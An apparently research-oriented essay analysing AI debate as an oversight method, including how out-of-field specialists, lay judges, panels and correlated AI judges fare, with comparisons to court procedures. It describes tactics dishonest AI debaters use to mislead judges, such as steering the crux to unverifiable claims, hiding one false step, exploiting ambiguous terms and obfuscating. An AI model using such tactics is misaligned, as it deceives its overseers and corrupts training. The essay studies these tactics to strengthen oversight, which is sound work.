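Neither judge is much use. Debate is supposed to avoid this problem by narrowing the dispute to one claim. If *h* is the probability that this claim falls in the specialist's home field, then

specialist's accuracy = 0.95*h* + 0.6(1 − *h*) = 0.6 + 0.35*h*.

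| Where the crux falls, with three fields | Specialist | Layperson |
|---|---:|---:|
| In any field, at random | 72% | 60% |
| Always outside the home field | 60% | 60% |
| Always in the home field | 95% | 60% |

If the crux is equally likely to fall in any of the *k* fields, *h* is 1/*k* and the specialist's advantage is 0.35/*k*. The advantage is 17.5 percentage points with two fields, about 12 with three and 3.5 with ten. Adding fields shrinks it but never removes it. The specialist does no better than a layperson only if the crux always falls outside the home field and the specialist's skill doesn't help there.

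### Checking one step of a long argument

Theoretical work supports treating the verdict as a check on a single claim. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) works out how little of a debate a judge needs to read. It defines a problem's "debate query complexity" as the smallest number of bits, or yes-or-no values, that the judge must look up in the question and the transcript to reach the right verdict every time.

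Their method treats a calculation as a network of *m* simple logic gates, each of which turns two input bits into one output bit. One debater writes down the output of every gate. The other names one gate whose stated output does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads the name of the gate, which takes log₂ *m* bits, then looks up its output and two inputs, for a total of

log₂ *m* + 3.

For a calculation with a million gates, the judge inspects about 23 bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that the judge can't manage with many fewer. If the answer depends on all *n* bits of the question, the judge must inspect at least log₂ *n* of them, and choosing at random what to inspect barely lowers that number.

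Reducing a debate to a single claim helps any judge who makes occasional mistakes. A specialist who judges 95% of claims correctly would get 20 in a row right only 36% of the time, but would be right 95% of the time if the debate reduced those 20 claims to one.

However, the judge in the theorem never makes a mistake on the step that the debaters select. The steps are also all of the same kind, and anyone with a table of logical operations can check them. The last step of a malpractice debate could be a point of medicine or law, and narrowing the debate to one legal claim doesn't help an ophthalmologist who can't check that claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debates between real language models need as few checks as the theory predicts, and how questions about human values would affect that number.

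*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) analyses a related setting in which the person may make mistakes. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly, and each application has to supply both rates. An AI's answers can influence which question comes next, so the limit on errors has to hold whatever course the conversation has taken. An ophthalmologist who judges 60% of legal claims correctly on average would not meet this requirement if the debaters could steer towards claims that the ophthalmologist judges correctly only 30% of the time.

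### Who chooses the crux

The malpractice case shows when a debater can steer the debate in this way. Suppose both sides agree that the doctor owed the patient a duty of care and that the patient suffered harm, but disagree about breach, which in this example is a question of law, and about causation, which is a question of medicine. Malpractice requires both, so the debater arguing for it has to defend both, while the opponent needs to defeat only one.

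If there was malpractice, the dishonest debater attacks, and it can choose whichever claim the judge knows less about. It will deny breach if the judge is an ophthalmologist and deny causation if the judge is a lawyer. If there was no malpractice, the honest debater attacks, but it can only attack a claim that is false. The table applies the model's percentages to each situation.

| What is true | Who chooses the crux | Ophthalmologist | Lawyer | Layperson |
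|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Breach and causation | Dishonest debater | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Causation, no breach | Neither: it is law | 60% | 95% | 60% |
| Breach, no causation | Neither: it is medicine | 95% | 60% | 60% |
| No breach, no causation | Honest debater | 95% | 95% | 60% |

If the four situations were equally common, either specialist would average 77.5%, well above the layperson. But neither would do better than a layperson in any case of real malpractice. A system trained on their verdicts could become good at recognising innocent doctors but remain poor at recognising negligent ones, and this would not be visible in the average accuracy.

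When there was malpractice, the opponent has to support its denial of breach with further claims, and the honest debater can still attack any that are false. If the opponent says that testing eye pressure is dangerous, for example, the ophthalmologist will know that this is false. A careful liar will therefore make only true medical claims and put the one false step in the legal argument.

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, describe experiments at OpenAI in late 2019 in which people who understood a tricky physics problem debated it in front of judges who didn't. One problem was whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble inside melts. Dishonest debaters often broke the problem down in a misleading way, then made claims that were individually true but led to the wrong answer. They also dodged questions and steered the debate away from the weak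 parts of their argument. The debates did not work reliably even when smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

The researchers responded by giving debates a stricter structure. Each side supports its position with two to four claims, and the other side objects to them. A debater can concede an objection or challenge it. The next round covers only one of the challenged objections, and the process repeats until the judge has only a narrow claim to decide. This makes it harder for a debater to change the subject, but somebody still has to choose which objection to pursue. Barnes and colleagues had no settled rule for this, so they let the dishonest debater choose in order to make the test hard.

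Outside an experiment, nobody knows which debater is dishonest, so a designer can't give the choice to the honest one. Choosing an objection at random would be fairer than letting the dishonest debater choose. But it would help the ophthalmologist only if the honest debater had a sound objection about medicine, and a careful liar would try not to give grounds for one.

A dishonest debater can also take advantage of words that mean different things in different fields. "Standard of care" can mean what doctors usually do or what the law requires of them. Barnes and colleagues found that dishonest debaters exploited ambiguity by claiming to have meant whatever suited them at the time. To counter this, they introduced a form of cross-examination that lets a debater question a copy of its opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The copy has no access to the later arguments, so it can't adjust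 its answer to fit them. If the copy says that "standard of care" meant ordinary practice and the opponent now says that it meant the legal requirement, an ophthalmologist can see the contradiction without knowing any law.

None of this works if the honest debater can't find the false step. A dishonest debater can make an argument so large that its opponent knows it must contain a flaw but can't say where. The debate may then never reach a crux in anyone's field. Barnes and colleagues did not solve this problem, and *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes a new protocol for it.

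### Better or worse than a layperson

The model also assumes that outside their home field, specialists are exactly as accurate as laypeople. They may do better, because general skills such as checking sources and spotting contradictions partly carry over, or worse, if they are confident about something that isn't true. The next table shows specialists' overall accuracy at three levels of accuracy outside the home field.

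| How often the crux is in the home field | 50% outside | 60% outside | 70% outside |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Never | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| One debate in three | 65% | 72% | 78% |
| Always | 95% | 95% | 95% |

A specialist who is right 70% of the time outside the home field beats the layperson wherever the crux falls. One who is right only 50% of the time beats the layperson only if

0.95*h* + 0.5(1 − *h*) > 0.6,

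which means that the crux has to fall in the home field in more than about 22% of debates. If the crux falls at random among five or more fields, this specialist is a worse judge than a layperson. The original argument concludes only that an expert may be as exposed as a layperson, so it could even understate the problem.

An ophthalmologist who assumes that following ordinary practice can't be negligent may well judge that point worse than a layperson, who may have no opinion about it. There is weak evidence that confidence makes such errors harder to correct. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, people who were less confident before a debate improved about four percentage points more than people who were more confident, but the difference could be due to chance.

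Honest debaters can correct a misconception only if they know the judge has it. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell describe an informal debate between two experts on a question in theoretical computer science. The lay judge misunderstood the question and decided that the liar was being honest. The mistake was simple, but the honest debater didn't realise the judge had made it and so never corrected it. In a second debate, the judge could ask questions throughout, which fixed the problem.

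Allowing questions might help less with an ophthalmologist who thinks they already know what "negligent" means and so has no obvious reason to ask.

### Questions that do not split by field

Each claim so far has belonged to one field, but even a narrower part of a question can draw on several, as in Ballantyne's free-will example.

Breach may not be a purely legal question either. If the law can require a reasonable precaution that the profession hasn't adopted, the judge has to decide whether testing young patients for glaucoma was reasonable. That depends on how common the disease is, how well the test works and how much care the law requires of a doctor. Even if the debaters agreed on all the medical facts and disputed only the law, somebody would still have to weigh those facts against the legal standard.

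Suppose a judge needs to get both a medical part and a legal part of such a claim right. Either specialist succeeds

0.95 × 0.6 = 57%

of the time, and a layperson succeeds 36% of the time. The specialist keeps a clear advantage but has no chance of reaching 95%, because no crux lies entirely in the home field. The true accuracy of both would be somewhat higher if two mistakes sometimes cancelled out and produced the right verdict by luck.

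Overlap between fields can also help a specialist. Ballantyne points out that biochemists and molecular biologists study some of the same questions with different methods. A biochemist judging a claim in molecular biology would probably do much better than 60%, so the model's sudden drop from 95% to 60% exaggerates the difference between neighbouring fields.

The model also leaves out connections between claims. Carro and colleagues tested whether a debate about one claim affects judgments about another claim on the same topic. For example, someone might read a debate about US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s and then answer a question about an accident in 2000. People answered these related questions correctly 58.4% of the time, almost the same as people who answered the question they had seen debated. The uncertainty range was 49% to 67%, so they may have been guessing. If verdicts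 do carry over, a mistaken one could mislead the judge about several other claims.

### Whether debate harms weaker judges

The model treats the judge's accuracy as fixed, but debate is meant to raise it. Irving and Askell conjecture that debate amplifies the strengths of judges above some threshold of ability and the weaknesses of judges below it. They add that the range between clear success and clear failure could be very wide, and that they don't know which side of the threshold people are on.

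Training could produce a threshold of this kind even if debate had no effect on the judge. Suppose a system is asked the same sort of question many times, and the judge favours the true answer with probability *p* each time. Giving the true answer earns an average reward of *p*, and the false one earns 1 − *p*. A system that learns to maximise its reward will settle on the true answer if *p* is above 50% and on the false one if it is below. A judge who is right 60% of the time could therefore train a system that is almost always right, while one who is right 40% of the time could train a system that is almost always wrong.

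This makes the pattern of a judge's errors more important than their number. If an ophthalmologist has a 60% chance of being right about each legal claim, the errors are random and the system can learn the truth about every claim. If the ophthalmologist is always right about six legal claims in ten and always wrong about the other four, the system will learn four falsehoods. A specialist's misconceptions about another field are likely to be systematic in this way. Voudouris (2026), in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, warns that debaters can exploit such errors.

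Carro and colleagues' experiments with AI judges offer some support for the idea that debate amplifies a judge's existing beliefs. They instructed models to hold either a true or a false general belief about a topic before reading a debate. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, debate raised accuracy from 91.4% to 93.4% when the belief was true and lowered it from 13.1% to 8.1% when it was false.

Starting below 50% doesn't always mean that a debate will make a judge worse. In the same study, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2% when it started with false beliefs, and the human judges also started below 50% and improved. The AI results are also hard to interpret because the models were instructed both to answer from the assigned point of view and to revise it if they read strong enough reasons. Some may have kept the assigned view because of the first instruction rather than because they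 failed to see the force of an argument.

The evidence doesn't fit well with a single threshold of general ability above which debate helps a judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Gemini 3 Flash could solve only 12.5% of a set of logic puzzles on its own, but debate made it better at judging other solutions to them. gpt-oss-20B could solve 59% of a set of programming problems, and debate didn't help it judge solutions. The puzzles were harder, so these figures aren't directly comparable. Among the three models that judged programming, debate helped only the most capable one, which solved 65% of the problems. These results would be consistent with a threshold that varies by type of question, but the size of the critic's advantage over the judge predicted them better than the judge's own ability did.

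The number of turns in a debate may also matter. In a study of debate training, Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge and found that it gained more from extra turns than the standard judge did. When the solution's author could reply to the critic, training with the weakened judge produced nearly the same accuracy as training with the standard judge and no reply. The critic still easily swayed the weakened judge. If this result extends to people, an out-of-field expert who is too weak a judge for a short debate might be good enough for a longer one. But the problems were mathematical, and a longer debate about law could include more claims the judge can't check.

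### How wrong verdicts spread

The reward calculation above assumes that a system can average its results over many similar debates. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies a harder situation in which every debate may concern a new question. In each round, one debater proposes an answer, both argue, and the judge gives a verdict. The debaters know the ways the judge might decide cases, but not which one the judge uses. They never see the true answer, so they can't tell a mistaken verdict from a correct one.

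Let *d* be the number of mistakes that even the best learner can't avoid when the judge makes no errors. Lechner and colleagues prove that for some learning problems, *w* wrong verdicts from the judge can force every learner to make a number of mistakes proportional to *d* × *w*. They also give a method whose expected number of mistakes is at most 16*dw* for any problem with a finite *d*.

In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees an answer after each guess and *w* of those answers are wrong, the number of mistakes is only *w* plus terms that grow more slowly. If 5% of the answers are wrong, the learner's error rate eventually approaches 5%. Debate has no such guarantee. If *d* is 10, then 50 wrong verdicts in 1,000 debates could lead to about 500 wrong answers, ignoring the constant in the formula, so even the specialist who is right 95% of the time could be too unreliable in the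 worst case.

One of their examples shows how this can happen. Every question has the same answer, either yes or no, and the debaters have to find out which. There are four possible pairs of arguments on each question, and one of them leads the judge to the wrong verdict. With no further errors, the debaters can learn the answer after fewer than nine mistakes on average, however many questions they face. Now suppose that a randomly chosen third of all verdicts are wrong whatever the debaters say. If the debaters choose their arguments at random, the verdict matches the true answer

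3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2

of the time. The verdicts are then no more informative than coin tosses.

By the same arithmetic, an out-of-field judge has little room for error. If a judge is right 60% of the time, forcing one verdict in six to be wrong lowers accuracy to 50%. For a judge who is right 95% of the time, nearly half of all verdicts would have to be forced wrong to do the same. In the detective-story debates by Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, added rhetoric moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points. A shift of that size against the truth would leave the 60% judge at 51.4%, barely better than chance, and the 95% judge at 86.4%.

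These are worst-case results, and Lechner and colleagues don't show that real debates resemble the learning problems they constructed. A real model also starts with much knowledge from earlier training, which could help it recover from a few bad verdicts. But their bounds apply to debaters who cooperate to learn what the judge would consider true. Opposing debaters can't do better in the worst case, because a cooperating pair could always copy their arguments. Opposing debaters can also do much worse. In one example where the judge makes no errors, they can be wrong in half of all rounds, while cooperating debaters give at most one wrong answer.

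## Panels of experts and matching judges to claims

If an ophthalmologist can't judge the legal half of a malpractice debate, the obvious remedy is to add a lawyer. Ballantyne gives researchers similar advice. He suspects that people have to "trespass" on fields outside their own to answer most important questions, and suggests they never do it alone. A colleague from the other field can supply its evidence, skills and likely objections. If that colleague tests an answer and thinks it sounds right, the answer becomes more reasonable to hold. Ballantyne compares this arrangement to a right of way across someone else's land.

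In a footnote, he raises a difficulty he does not try to solve. An ophthalmologist who doesn't know the law can't easily tell whether a particular lawyer describes it accurately, or what to do if that lawyer disagrees with other qualified lawyers. The problem is milder when recruiting debate judges, because the recruiter can test candidates on legal questions with known answers. But somebody has to write the test, and a lawyer who does well on contracts may know little about malpractice.

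A panel with the right members still needs a good way to reach a joint verdict, because a poor method can leave most of their knowledge unused.

### Sending claims to specialists or voting on them

The one-judge model assumed a specialist who judges 95% of claims correctly in the home field and 60% elsewhere, no better than a layperson. Now suppose that a question rests on three claims from three fields, and that a panel has one specialist from each field. Suppose also that the specialists make their mistakes independently. If each claim goes only to the specialist in its field, the panel gets all three right

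0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 86%

of the time, compared with 34% for one specialist working alone.

Alternatively, all three specialists could vote on every claim. Each claim then has one voter who is right 95% of the time and two who are right 60% of the time. The majority is right if the specialist is right and at least one outsider agrees, or if the specialist is wrong and both outsiders are right:

0.95 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.4) + 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 82%.

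The chance of getting all three claims right is 0.816³, or about 54%. Voting also takes nine judgments, while sending each claim to its specialist takes three.

Voting does worse because when the outsiders overrule the specialist, the specialist is usually right. They outvote a correct specialist on 0.95 × 0.16, or 15.2%, of claims and correct a mistaken one on only 0.05 × 0.36, or 1.8%. In the glaucoma debate, an ophthalmologist and a statistician could outvote the lawyer on the standard of care even when the lawyer is right.

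A debater trained against this panel would need to persuade only the two members who don't know the law. If rhetoric lowered each one's accuracy from 60% to 40%, the majority would be right 62% of the time. A panel that left the claim to the lawyer would still be right 95% of the time.

Giving some votes more weight could solve this. By Bayes' theorem, an independent vote from someone who is right 95% of the time should multiply the odds on an answer by 0.95/0.05, or 19. A vote from someone who is right 60% of the time should multiply them by 1.5. Two outsiders who agree multiply the odds by only 2.25, so the specialist should always prevail over them. It would take eight outsiders in agreement to outweigh one specialist. In a small panel, ideal weighting therefore gives the same verdicts as sending each claim to its specialist, and both methods require knowing who the specialist is.

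Even an unweighted panel can be better than a single judge. If the debate comes down to one claim, the panel judges it correctly 82% of the time, whichever of the three fields it belongs to. A single specialist is right 72% of the time if the claim is equally likely to come from each field, and 60% of the time if a debater can always steer the dispute outside the specialist's field.

A developer could also train only on unanimous verdicts. In the model, all three specialists agree on the right answer for 34.2% of claims and on the wrong one for 0.8%. The developer would discard about two thirds of the claims, but 98% of the remaining verdicts would be correct.

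### When votes on the parts and the whole disagree

A panel can vote on each claim or on which debater won. The two methods can produce opposite verdicts even if no judge changes their mind. Suppose three judges hold the following opinions in a malpractice case, which requires both a breach of duty and harm caused by the breach.

| Judge | Breach? | Caused the harm? | Malpractice? |
|---|---|---|---|
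| Ophthalmologist | Yes | No | No |
| Lawyer | No | Yes | No |
| Statistician | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

In a malpractice case, most of a panel can believe there was a breach, and most can believe it caused the harm, while most also believe there was no malpractice. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox. The majority opinions conflict even though each judge is consistent. This can happen even with large majorities. If a question depends on three claims and a different fifth of the panel rejects each one, each claim has 80% support, but only 40% of the panel accepts all three.

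In *Group knowledge and group rationality*, the political theorist Christian List separates the demand that a group's judgments be consistent with one another from the demand that they be true. He argues that whether a group can meet these demands depends in important part on how it combines its members' judgments. In the malpractice case, drawing the conclusion from the majority's view of each claim removes the inconsistency, but the majority could still be wrong about a claim.

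For training by debate, the truth of the verdict matters most. Suppose a conclusion holds only if all three claims in the model are true. The table shows how often each method reaches the right conclusion.

| What is true | Each claim to its specialist | Vote on each claim | Vote on the conclusion |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All three claims | 86% | 54% | 27% |
| Two claims, with one false | 95% | 88% | 94% |

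Voting on the conclusion works badly when the conclusion is true, because a specialist accepts it only after judging all three claims correctly. Each specialist does so 34% of the time, and a majority of them does so even less often. The method works better when one claim is false, because a judge reaches the wrong conclusion only by accepting all three claims, including the false one. A panel that votes this way would too often reject any answer that needs several things to be true, such as a finding of malpractice.

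Researchers usually ask a debate judge only who won, so a panel would vote on the conclusion by default. That isn't a problem if the debate leaves only one claim in dispute and every judge knows which one. But judges from different fields might disagree about which claim that is. An ophthalmologist could think the debate depended on a pressure reading, while a lawyer who read the same transcript thought it depended on the standard of care.

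### Mistakes that judges share

The case for voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who published a theorem about juries in 1785. If every voter is right more than half the time and their errors are independent, the majority vote of a larger group is more likely to be right than that of a smaller one. Three laypeople who are each right 60% of the time would be right about 65% of the time by majority vote, and about 65 of them would match a specialist who is right 95% of the time. If each were right only 40% of the time, adding voters would make the majority less accurate, and a majority vote of 65 would be right about 5% of the time.

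Real judges often make the same mistakes. A common measure of how much this reduces the information in their votes is

effective number of judges = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*),

where *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation between two judges' errors. If the errors are independent, *ρ* is 0 and every judge counts in full. If the judges always err on the same questions, *ρ* is 1 and the whole group counts as one. With a correlation of 0.2, the 65 laypeople are worth fewer than five independent judges, and no number of additional laypeople would raise the total above five.

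Shared mistakes can also cancel the advantage of having a specialist on the panel. If the two outsiders in the model always made the same mistakes, they would always vote together and decide every verdict. The panel would then be right about 60% of claims and would get all three right 22% of the time, the same as a single layperson. This could easily happen in the glaucoma case, because people without legal training may share a misconception about negligence.

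Researchers have measured shared mistakes most thoroughly in AI judges. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models to choose the better of two answers and compared their choices with trusted labels. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven companies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

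| Judges | Number | Error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hossain and colleagues: five open-weight models, each with two kinds of prompt | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Kohli: models from seven companies | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |

In Kohli's main test, the nine models reached 72.0% accuracy by majority vote, and the best of them reached 71.8% alone. On two similar tests, the best model beat the panel. Kohli estimates that panels of equally accurate but independent judges would have scored 8 to 22 percentage points higher on the three tests. Weighting votes by each model's accuracy, or using a standard statistical method for combining unreliable votes, closed at most 11% of that gap.

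Unanimity was also weaker evidence of a correct answer than it would be among independent judges. All nine models agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were right on 90.9% of those, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been unanimously wrong. The test counted the answer chosen by most of 100 people as correct, so some of the shared errors may have been defensible readings of ambiguous sentences. But Kohli found a similar correlation, 0.44, on a test of answer quality with fixed correct answers.

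Choosing models from different companies did little to make their errors independent. The most correlated pair in Kohli's panel, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies. Asking one model several times helps even less. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found correlations of 0.66 to 0.97 between repeated votes by the same model. On a deliberately misleading test, going from one vote to five raised a small model's accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%, still below chance. Kenton and colleagues used eight votes from one model to set the rewards in debate training. Those votes probably showed how strongly the model favoured an answer and added little independent evidence about whether that answer was right.

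Independence helps only if the judges are also accurate, and Hossain and colleagues warn that the effective number of independent judges doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be. Their three leading models were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges, but their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time. A mixed panel of 11 strong and weak models was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges and scored 91.5%. On a test about safe answers, where the leading models were much less accurate, the mixed panel scored higher, at 71.3% against 68.0%.

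An average correlation can also hide the mistakes that matter most for a panel of specialists. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors are concentrated in a small group of judges, the measured correlation can fall even as majority decisions become less reliable. They tested a remedy that gives more weight to a majority if judges outside the vulnerable group support it. In the glaucoma case, this would mean checking whether the lawyer agrees. Identifying the vulnerable group requires some information about where its members go wrong, such as a small sample of questions with known answers. No fixed method worked best for every pattern of errors. When they trained a program to choose a method and applied it to eight new sets of factual questions, it chose ordinary majority voting every time.

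People may be more independent of one another than models are. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators were equivalent to between four and six independent judges on the sentence tests. But those annotators were reading everyday sentences, and specialists who trained at the same schools and read the same journals could share more mistakes.

Some AI judges resemble the specialist in the model quite closely. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, correctly judged 95.9% of mathematics solutions and 58.7% of answers to general reasoning questions. It could see the correct answer in both cases, so the task was easier than judging a debate. Laddha and colleagues also formed every possible three-judge jury from their five best judges. The best jury scored 89.61%, compared with 89.55% for the best judge alone.

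Laddha and colleagues picked jurors for their overall accuracy, and those jurors made many of the same mistakes, so their result doesn't show that panels of specialists are useless. The researchers suggest that voting might help more when judges have different weaknesses, but choosing such judges requires knowing which questions each gets wrong. They didn't test sending each question to the judge that was best at that type of question.

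### Groups judging after a debate

Carro and colleagues tested several ways of combining judges in their experiments on unfamiliar science and technology. For the human votes, they grouped individual verdicts they had already collected into 72 sets of three, each from people who had read the same debate. The three judges in a set never spoke to each other, and none was a specialist.

| Method | Before the debate | After the debate |
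|---|---:|---:|
| Majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Ordinary and weighted voting each gained about 19 percentage points after the debate, or 14 of the 72 groups. Weighted voting had the highest accuracy of any method tried with people, but it led ordinary voting by only two groups both before and after the debate, which could easily be chance. The results after the debate are close to the 65% that three independent people would reach by majority vote if each were right 60% of the time.

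Shared misconceptions also limited these groups. In half of them, most members had started with a false general belief about the topic. After the debate, weighted voting gave the right answer in 44% of those groups, compared with 86% of the groups where most members had started with a true one. The debate had improved both kinds of group.

In a separate experiment, 127 people discussed the debate in small online groups for three to ten minutes before giving a final answer. A coordinator encouraged everyone to take part. Accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. In another experiment, people discussed the debate with two AI models, each arguing for one of the answers. Their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, a change that could be due to chance.

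Discussion could be more useful among specialists such as a lawyer and an ophthalmologist, who can teach each other, than among these participants, who all knew little about the subject. But the AI panels in the same study show how a correct minority can lose an argument. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. A judge who disagreed with the other two changed its answer 54% of the time, compared with 5% for judges in the majority.

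Even when they didn't have to agree, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer more often (25.8%) than a wrong one (17.7%). A lone lawyer on a panel of non-lawyers would be in this position on every legal claim. If people behave similarly, a protocol should record the lawyer's verdict before the discussion and should not force the panel to agree.

Discussion did improve AI panels that mixed different models. Accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven judges drawn from five models, but fell from 50.9% to 48.1% in panels of seven copies of one model, a drop that could be chance. In the mixed panels, judges in the minority were more likely to abandon a wrong answer than a right one. Carro and colleagues also gave the mixed judges personas that differed in age, background and other traits, so the improvement could come from the models, the personas or both. They call their results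 on groups preliminary, and they didn't test voting in mixed panels.

### How courts bring in a second field

Courts have dealt with questions that need both law and science for much longer than AI researchers have. The Unified Patent Court, which has heard patent cases for a group of EU countries since 2023, has both legally and technically qualified judges. A central division panel normally has two legal judges and one technical judge from the relevant field. Local panels have three legal judges and can add a technical one, and appeal panels normally have three legal judges and two technical ones.

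The court also requires its technical judges to know the law that applies to patent cases. This reduces the risk of misunderstanding between the two fields, but few people have both kinds of training, and it would be hard to find judges with the right training for every combination of fields a debate might cover.

The panels decide by majority, and the technical judges are always outnumbered. The legal judges may well defer to a chemist about chemistry, but the voting rule doesn't require it. A panel that followed the model's best method would let the technical judge decide the technical claims and the legal judges the legal ones.

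Other courts leave the decision with lawyers or a jury but change how they hear from experts. Learned Hand proposed in 1901 that an expert or board of experts called by neither side should advise jurors on general truths in its field. US federal judges can now appoint an expert of their own, and English courts can tell the two sides to share one. Both arrangements remove the expert's incentive to favour the side that pays. But a judge who can't evaluate the expert's reasoning may adopt the expert's answer, mistakes included, with no opposing expert to point them out.

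In concurrent evidence, a procedure Australian courts did much to develop, the opposing experts testify together. They typically meet first and write down what they agree and disagree about. In court, they answer the same questions in turn and can question each other, while the judge leads the discussion. Like an AI debate, this procedure narrows the dispute and exposes each side to someone who can find its errors. It also has the same weakness, because the judge must still decide any technical point on which the experts continue to disagree.

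Courts seldom learn the true answer to a case, so it is hard to measure whether any of these arrangements makes verdicts more accurate. A successful appeal shows only that other judges disagreed. Debate researchers can use questions with known answers, so they could compare a mixed panel, a neutral adviser and a single judge directly.

### Assigning claims and combining the answers

A patent comes with an official classification of its technology, which helps a court to find a judge from the right field. The crux of a debate has no such label, so someone has to decide which specialist should judge it. If that person sends a share *e* of claims to the wrong specialist, the panel's accuracy on each claim is

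0.95(1 − *e*) + 0.6*e* = 0.95 − 0.35*e*.

If one claim in ten goes to the wrong judge, the panel is right about 91.5% of claims and gets all three right 77% of the time. Sending claims to specialists remains better than an unweighted vote until about 38% of claims are misdirected. This assumes the mistakes are random. A debater that learned which legal claims look medical could build its case on those, and the ophthalmologist would then judge nearly all of them.

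The specialists could decide which claims fall in their field, but an ophthalmologist may sincerely regard the standard of care as a medical matter. The debaters could also propose a field for each claim. If they disagreed, a cautious protocol could send the claim to both specialists and use the verdict only if they gave the same answer. In the model, the two specialists would agree on 59% of such claims and be right on about 97% of those. The other 41% would go undecided, and they might include many of the claims that most need judging.

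Some claims belong to two fields. For example, whether it was reasonable not to test a young patient for glaucoma is a question of both law and ophthalmology. A panel can combine conditional answers, which don't help a lone judge who has to name a winner. The lawyer could say that omitting a test is a breach if the test is cheap, safe and likely enough to prevent serious harm, and the ophthalmologist could say whether the test meets those conditions. If each is right 95% of the time, both are right about 90% of the time, compared with 57% for either specialist judging the whole claim alone.

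The person who combines these answers needs little knowledge of medicine or law as long as the two specialists use their words in the same way. But "likely enough" has no medical definition and no precise legal one. The ophthalmologist can estimate how many patients the test would save, and the lawyer can describe what courts have expected of doctors in other cases. Someone still has to decide whether that number is enough, and a debater could win by persuading that person.
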